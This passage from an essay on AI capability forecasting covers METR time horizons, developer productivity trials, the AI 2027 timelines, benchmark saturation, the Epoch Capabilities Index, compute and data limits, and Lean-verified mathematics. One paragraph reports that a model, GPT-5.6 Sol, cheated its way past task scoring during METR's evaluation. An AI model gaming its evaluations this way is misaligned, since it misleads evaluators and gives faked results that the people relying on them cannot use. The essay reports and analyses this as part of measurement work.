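The delay is greater for work that needs a 99% success rate. On the logistic curve, with METR's average β of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a delay of four and a half years. Toby Ord has proposed a different curve, in which a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human. On Ord's curve, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter and the delay is about three and a half years. METR found that the logistic curve fits better, but METR has too few tasks to test either curve at such high success rates,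 where a few faulty tasks would spoil the measurement.

People would not look very reliable on this test either. METR's contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task, but their 50% horizon, measured the same way as the models', was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because the contractors had an incentive to give up early and move to a task they could finish.

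### Other kinds of work

Rein gives three reasons for METR's focus on software. The danger that most concerns METR is AI that speeds up AI research, which is largely software work. Labs were training hardest on software tasks, so progress would appear there first. Programs can also check the results. Rein grants that focusing on software overstates what models can do elsewhere. A reader of Witkin's article recalls Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, predicting that the trend would not hold for other kinds of tasks.

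METR looked into this four months after the paper. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses published scores on nine other benchmarks, together with measured or estimated human times:

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
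| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Growth was exponential or slightly faster in every domain where METR could measure it, which counts against the prediction that Marcus reportedly made. But the levels differed by as much as a factor of 50. Computer use trailed software by that much, which is between five and six doublings, or about two years. Self-driving was improving so slowly that applying the software trend to it would have produced a badly wrong forecast. The method doesn't work for videos, because questions about long videos are hardly more difficult for a model than questions about short ones.

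These estimates are rough, partly because many of the benchmarks had no human timings. Thomas Kwa estimated the times for one mathematics exam partly from his own experience of taking it. People also tend to build benchmarks for abilities they expect to improve soon. Management and nursing, the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States, are hardly represented in any of them. AI will be able to do whole jobs only when it has acquired the last skills they require, but METR had only one or two benchmarks where models were far behind.

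### A trial with experienced developers

In the same month, METR published an experiment that seemed to contradict its own graph. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI saves skilled programmers time on their own projects. The 16 developers worked on large, well-known open-source programs, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, to which each had contributed for about five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens.

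| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to the code they accepted. The slowdown was larger on the work they knew best. The study had only sixteen participants, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing to beginners or to new, small projects, where AI might well help.

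The result fits the time horizons better than it appears to. The tasks took about two hours on average, but the developers knew the code thoroughly. If METR's ratio of 5 to 18 applies, a contractor would have needed 10 to 36 hours, far longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes. METR's graph was therefore no reason to expect the model to complete much of this work alone. Automatic scoring also explains part of the gap. In a preliminary test, an agent running the same model often wrote code that did the main job but left out documentation and tests that the projects required.

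The experiment cast more doubt on people's impressions of AI as evidence. After using AI for many hours, the developers still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time. The experiment also made Rein less sure what a given horizon implies. His rough threshold for concern was a 40-hour horizon, at which a lab might hand weeks of work to AI and speed up its research considerably. He said he would have been more confident in that threshold before the experiment.

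METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed over 800 tasks in total. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who run several agents at once also can't easily say how long any one task took.

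In the raw figures, the returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower, and the new ones were 4% faster. METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, since the missing people and tasks are those for which AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, fills in the missing cases with deliberately high values and estimates an overall speedup of 20%. The returning developers' change from slower to faster suggests real progress within a year, but the intervals from the two trials overlap. The developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't establish that it makes them faster, because they badly misjudged its effect on their speed in the first trial.

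### How AI 2027 turned the trend into dates

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, a few weeks after METR's paper. Its forecasters say they had formed their views before they saw METR's graph, but they based one of their published methods on it. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The first method extends METR's trend to the horizon that such a system would need, then adds time for making the system fast and cheap enough.

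The forecasters considered it quite likely that each doubling would take less time than the one before, and in this version of their model the time falls by 10% with each doubling. They argued that going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills, whereas a system that can manage a month-long project needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one. In the original model, they gave such acceleration a 45% probability and gave a lower probability to doublings that take progressively longer.

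A calculation shows how much this matters. Start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, and suppose that the first doubling takes four months:

| Horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | August 2027 | December 2026 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | June 2027 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | November 2029 | September 2027 |

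If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the forecast date for a superhuman coder is nearly the same whether it requires a one-month or a ten-year horizon. The doubling times, in months, form a geometric series (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ...) whose sum never exceeds 40, so the horizon grows without limit as June 2028 approaches. If every doubling takes four months, the dates for those two horizons are more than two years apart.

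Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI able to do every task that experts can do would by definition have an infinite horizon, so if one is ever built, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later suggested that this could happen because a model that notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep working on a task of any length, as long as it can easily check the work. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that a superhuman system only has to exceed what one person can do in a lifetime, which exponential growth reaches after a finite number of doublings.

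Even if growth has to accelerate eventually, it is unclear when that starts, and METR's data in 2025 were not enough to tell. New models that year were above the seven-month trend line, as the forecasters noted, but they would also have been above it if growth were steady with a four-month doubling time. After one year, the two columns of the table differ by only 0.4 of a doubling, which makes the accelerating horizon about 30% longer, and the error bars on a single model's horizon were wide. After two years, the accelerating horizon is more than six times as long. Rein thought that fitting changes of slope to 10 or 15 points was "pretty sketchy". In September 2025, when METR had measured GPT-5 at about two and a quarter hours, his low-confidence guess was steady exponential growth with a four-month doubling time.

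So the early dates in this method came largely from a judgment about how skills build on one another. METR's measurements were consistent with that judgment but did not support it over the alternatives. The forecasters were open about the assumption, and their median dates for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2033, though the people who wrote the scenario considered 2027 the single most likely year. In May 2025 Eli Lifland revised the model and moved his dates somewhat later. AI Futures Project's next model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

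## 2026: hard tests are exhausted and longer ones are built

By 2026, the models were outgrowing the tests that forecasters used to follow them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the usual life cycle, using MMLU as the example. Scores had risen to about 90% by 2025, and then companies stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93%. Harder tests took over, and some of them wore out much faster:

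| Test | What it asks | Early best score | Later score | Change of test or set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzles, harder than those o3 solved in 2024 | Under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Small games that come without instructions | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, at the March 2026 release) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Two set-ups, two scores |
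| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 50 problems became a corrected set of 43 in June 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in subjects from chemistry to law | 13.4% (o3-mini, early 2025) | 44.7% (Gemini 3.1, April 2026) | – |

Lee gives the scores for Humanity's Last Exam, and Google announced the later ARC-AGI-2 score. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the FrontierMath scores. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared Tier 4 saturated fourteen months after launching it.

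The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets, because Epoch AI had to correct errors in 42% of the problems. The correction can't account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but even a perfect model might have scored well below 100% on the uncorrected set. Epoch AI has since reviewed a range of benchmarks, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that some common ones have severe issues.

How quickly models exhaust a test is also a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. The test's designers choose its difficulty, and labs can train on similar problems once it is public.

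### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. People can solve every game in it. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score used a different harness, which is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves.

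Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use features that its developer designed, in this case OpenAI's tools for managing context. A long game can produce more text than a model can read at once, so these tools keep some of it and shorten or drop the rest. The player has to infer the game's rules from earlier moves, so having a good record of those moves probably explains much of the gap.

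ARC Prize uses the 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in July. The 99.9% better shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software around it. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the test is true only of the higher score. Comparing 30.16% with 99.9% would count the effect of changing the surrounding software as six weeks of progress in the models.

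### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests together

Since no single test lasts long enough to cover several years, Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The underlying method, item response theory, comes from the design of school and university exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets it out for a related mathematics index. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

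**P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = a × (θ − b)**

This is the same logistic curve that METR fits to its tasks, except that the difficulty comes out of the fit and METR's comes from human working time. The ECI applies the idea to whole benchmarks, each with one difficulty and one slope. Suppose two tests have a slope of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 4, and three invented models take both:

| Ability of the model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
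|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

The easy test hardly separates the two stronger models, and the hard one is nearly useless for the weakest. But the model in the middle gets informative scores on both, which show how much harder the second test is. Enough overlaps like this make it possible to compare GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra, although few tests would suit both.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Epoch AI could add 100 to every ability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, and the predicted scores would stay the same. It therefore fixes the scale by giving two models chosen values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. The other values below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra:

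| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Growth rates measured between individual models are noisy, but the jump in late 2024 coincides with the first reasoning models. Epoch AI finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

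It is harder to say how much a point is worth. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale like degrees Celsius, on which each extra unit represents the same amount of change. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The ECI partly meets this objection, because each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor. But equal factors are not necessarily equally useful, so a straight line on the ECI does not prove that AI is becoming more useful at a constant rate, nor does a bend in it prove that the rate has changed.

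Time horizons offer one way to interpret ECI points. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had tested, five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months. The rule describes only models that METR could measure, and by 2026 the newest models were becoming too capable for METR to measure.

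### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A curve that can bend will usually fit past data better than a straight line, even when the bend is due to chance. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, used it to predict the later scores, and recorded the errors. Then they added the next model, refitted the curve, and repeated this to the end of the series. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors in the first six months of each forecast.

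They compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line, meaning constant progress. Another consisted of two separate straight lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. The others bent upward by varying amounts, up to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers applied all eight to four measures:

| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration? |
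|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Competition and research-level problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | Writing code for machine learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

On the three measures that accelerated, the pair of straight lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The finding held across several ways of preparing the data, including one that kept only each company's main numbered releases and another that stopped frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

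Epoch AI thinks the lack of acceleration on WeirdML may be because labs have not used RL to train models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where it can't. WeirdML is the exception one would expect if the acceleration came from training on checkable problems, though one exception out of four measures is only slight evidence for that explanation.

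The test does not settle whether progress moved to a faster pace and stayed there, as two straight lines would mean, or keeps speeding up, as a hyperbola would mean. On any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. This question matters most for long forecasts, because curves that make almost the same predictions over six months can disagree widely over three years, just as the steady and shrinking doubling times behind *AI 2027* do.

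Results since April slightly favor the straight-line trends. GPT-6 Astra scored about what a rise of 14 to 16 points a year would predict. Anthropic's models may be an exception. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that their scores on the company's internal index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

### METR's measure reaches its ceiling

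At the start of 2026, METR replaced its original measurements with Time Horizon 1.1, which added tasks and ran them on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old error bars. It left out some old models because they were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed changes to the scaffolding. The time horizon doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

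These faster rates depended on the newest models, which were also the hardest to measure. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader from two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

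The interval is wide because the horizon is where the fitted curve crosses 50%, and locating that point requires failures as well as successes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the data did little to rule out a very long horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and probably explains why Becker's figure is higher than 12 hours.) Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

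The obvious remedy was to add longer tasks, but the longest already took people about 30 hours. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubted that many experienced programmers would spend several weeks on one, since some would have to leave their jobs.

In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The result was widely discussed on social media. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes people asking whether AI was "taking off".

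Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that the same set could still measure plenty of improvement at 80% or 95%. He also pointed out that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI, which covers more than software. He thought much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, so it might not extend to less formal problems.

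Marcus was right about how much room the tests had left. Naam gives the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview as four hours, far below the length of the longest tasks. That makes the 80% series more trustworthy for 2026, but it does not make progress look slower, because the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at practically the same rate in METR's original data. Marcus's doubt about less formal problems was a stronger objection, and it could not yet be settled with METR's tasks.

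METR ran into another difficulty in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on some tasks, and METR got three incompatible time horizons depending on how it scored the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Suppose, for illustration, that on 16-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, cheats its way past the scoring program in 30%, and fails in the other 30%. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if those attempts are left out. With METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling, these rates correspond to horizons of about 43, 10 and 22 hours. Which one to use depends on the purpose. Someone worried about what a model could do if it tried would not want to treat every cheating attempt as inability, but an employer would count them as failures because a faked result is of no use.

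### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's new task set, TH2, on 20 November 2026. TH2 adds tasks that are far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In April, Lee calculated that models would be able to complete week-long tasks some time in 2027 if that length kept doubling every six or seven months, so they reached this point earlier than he projected.

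The older measurements roughly agree with the new rate. They rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. But this is a loose check, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain and the tasks changed between the two measurements.

For the very long tasks, METR used estimates of how long humans would take, which avoids the expense Lee described but adds another source of error. If the estimates were twice too high, Astra's 40-hour work week would be 20 hours, and there would have been only 0.7 doublings in the seven months since Opus 4.6 instead of 1.7. An error like that matters less in a series that covers several years.

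ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in METR's human times through to the horizons and the doubling time:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Treat human times as uncertain | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Take people's failed attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume all times are off by as much as individual people differ | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 |
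| Any of the variations tried | The doubling time changes by less than 10% |

A factor of 2.3 in either direction puts a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that moves a forecast by only about four months either way. A wrong doubling time would shift the forecast more, and ErnestScribbler names one bias that could cause it. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart indicates. Witkin had worried about the opposite error, that recorded times are too long for the longest tasks. Outsiders would need more data from METR to tell which of them is closer to the truth.

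### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update also included tasks that a program can't easily grade. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

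Such work has no quick, clear score for reinforcement learning to train on, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction is right. The results therefore fit Epoch AI's warning about where the acceleration was found.

The results measure performance at one point in time, however, so they provide little evidence of how fast it is improving. Scores on the MATH benchmark were also very low in 2021, a year before the best one passed 50%. METR would need to give the same judgment tasks to several generations of models to tell whether performance is improving slowly, quickly from a low start, or not at all. The designs also had to satisfy METR's own staff, who know what their organization needs better than almost any newcomer would.

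AI agents succeed at real work less often than the headline time horizon implies, even when judgment is not the main difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

METR has also tried a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. It needs neither a pass mark nor a longest task. Agents are better value than people below that budget and worse value above it, because they find cheap improvements quickly and then run out of ideas.

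METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record set in March 2026. When METR checked the results, it found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 had gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

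So the best agent in that trial was worth using for about the first $3,300 of work on a problem that skilled people had already improved many times. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and the trial came before Astra. But the measure reflects the price of computing as well as the model's ability, and unlike a fixed set of tasks, it can't saturate as long as further improvement is possible.

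### What has been checked in mathematics

Some of the most striking results of autumn 2026 came in mathematics, where a computer can check even a very long argument. Most mathematicians who check proofs this way use a program called Lean. Once a theorem and its proof are written in Lean's formal language, a small core program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the previous ones and the accepted axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means.

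On 6 October OpenAI published 722 maths manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI said the others could contain errors. The number of correct new theorems could therefore be well below 722.

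Mathematicians have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much more thoroughly. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

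The checkers had to exclude several ways in which such a proof could be worthless:

| Possible flaw | How people checked for it |
|---|---|
| The code proves an easier statement | Two independent tools confirmed that the statement matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib |
| The code assumes something unproven | Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
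| Lean's kernel has a bug | Other checkers, written independently, also accepted the proof, and two of these have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one |
| The files contain malicious code | The checkers worked on an exported copy that cannot run anything |

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks on the kernel and the exported copy. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes the other checks and adds that dozens of people recompiled the code without finding an error. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors. The proof also covers a generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not every wider version of the conjecture.

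On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The logic is about as well checked as any proof of this length could be within days, so the delay doesn't reflect doubt about it, but Alpöge admits that he does not yet follow all the arguments himself. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. He also lists newer claims, including one from Anthropic to have settled a major question about the difficulty of algebraic computation (VP versus VNP).

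Nobody has independently checked how the work was divided. According to Alpöge, the work took about six weeks and produced more than 250,000 pages. He says he chose some of the directions while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. If his account is accurate, a model contributed most of the last steps to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. No benchmark score would have led a forecaster to expect that in 2026. But the result can't be placed on METR's chart, because a time horizon depends on how often a model fails as well as on its best success, and Anthropic has not said how many other famous problems Claude tried and failed to solve.

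## 2025 and 2026: whether compute, data, power and money can keep growing

The trends in AI capability have lasted because labs put far more resources into each generation of models than into the last. When one input became expensive, another made up for it, as reinforcement learning (RL) did for pretraining in 2024. Each input has its own growth rate and limit, and labs need money for nearly all the inputs.

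### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. The largest training runs give a slightly lower rate. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, higher than its estimate for any earlier model. That is roughly a 1,600-fold increase in five years, or a little over fourfold a year.

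Not every flagship model follows this trend. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier numbered GPT had used more than its predecessor. OpenAI could get a larger improvement for its money by adding RL to a smaller model, which was also cheaper to run. Epoch AI did not expect this to last once RL compute caught up with pretraining compute.

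Labs have mostly kept secret how much compute they used to train their 2026 models, so outsiders have to infer it from prices. Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, so Todd guessed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was about five times larger. He thought an unusually large training run might explain why Mythos was ahead of trend on coding tasks. If so, Anthropic had brought forward some later progress and could not repeat the jump every few months. But prices also include a profit margin, so they are weak evidence of compute.

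### Chips and power

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI looked at four possible limits on training: power, chip production, data, and the delay in passing signals between chips. Power was the tightest limit, but Epoch AI still thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would be feasible by the end of the decade.

An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, so a gigawatt can run about 700,000 of them. At 40% of their top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would do about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. That is four times Grok 4's total, but only a hundredth of what Epoch AI considered feasible. A company could reach that level with five gigawatts, a nine-month run, and chips that do seven times as much work per watt.

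Epoch AI expected single sites of one to five gigawatts by 2030. xAI planned its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis at about a gigawatt, so the lower end of that range arrived early. Training compute would have to grow 400-fold from Grok 4 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations. At fourfold a year, that would take 4.3 years, until late 2029. The projection was therefore roughly on course in 2025, but it is hard to check since then because the totals for 2026 are missing.

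Power and chips are more likely to slow this growth than to stop it suddenly. Companies can build a data centre in a year or two, but a large grid connection in the United States often takes longer, so some generate their own electricity with gas turbines. Memory chips have been scarce since late 2025 because AI processors need large amounts of very fast memory and the factories that make it take years to build.

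Compute shortages raise prices. Todd reports that the price of renting compute historically fell about 30% a year, but rose 30% in four months in early 2026. A lab that triples its spending gets 4.3 times as much compute if the price falls 30%, but only 2.3 times as much if it rises 30%.

### Data

*Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and for repeated training on the same text. It predicts that labs will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026.

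Under the scaling laws, a lab that increases model size and data in equal proportion needs √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens each year if its compute grows fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. At that rate, a model would need the entire estimated stock of 300 trillion about 3.7 years later, at the start of 2028. If the stock is three times larger or smaller than estimated, the date moves by 1.4 years.

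Labs now depend less on human-written text. They use models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions and rewritten documents, and keep what passes a check. For RL they build environments, simulated workplaces that each contain a task and a program to score the result. Models can attempt each task any number of times, so good tasks with reliable scoring become the scarce resource. Work that needs judgment is hard to score, so the shortage of data may limit which skills improve rather than how much compute labs can use.

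### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ so much

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 a year, according to published estimates. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year under the low estimate, doubling every three months, and 300-fold under the high one, doubling every six weeks.

The low figure comes from comparing pretraining methods over a long period. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient in about ten years, or 2.7 times a year. The high figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher compares the compute used to train the first model to reach a benchmark score with the compute used to train later models that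 match it. The later models benefit from better data and RL. They can also learn from a larger model's answers, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train that larger model. A lab at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so the high figure is a poor measure of how fast the best models improve.

The compute needed to match a given model also can't keep falling 60-fold a year for long. At that rate, matching GPT-4 after three years would take about 10²⁰ operations, roughly what OpenAI used for the first GPT in 2018.

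*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures efficiency directly in two ways. One groups models of similar capability and picks out each model that used less compute than any before it. The other keeps compute within a factor of √2 of a reference level and measures how much capability rises. Both are sensitive to timing. If a lab matches a month-old model with a fifth of the compute, extending that rate over a year gives an annual gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, even though the one-month gain may have taken years of research.

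Even the long-run estimate may reflect more than better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on how much compute a lab uses. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of new methods might make training only 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period. The gains are far larger at the scale of 2023's models. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 72% of them came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from DeepMind's Chinchilla result on how to divide compute between model size and data.

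Labs have already made both of those changes, and forecasters can't count on another as large as the transformer arriving on schedule. If efficiency gains grow with scale, some of the apparent improvement in methods comes from using more compute, so a slowdown in compute would also slow measured efficiency gains. Forecasters who multiply the growth rates of compute and efficiency usually treat them as independent.

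### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

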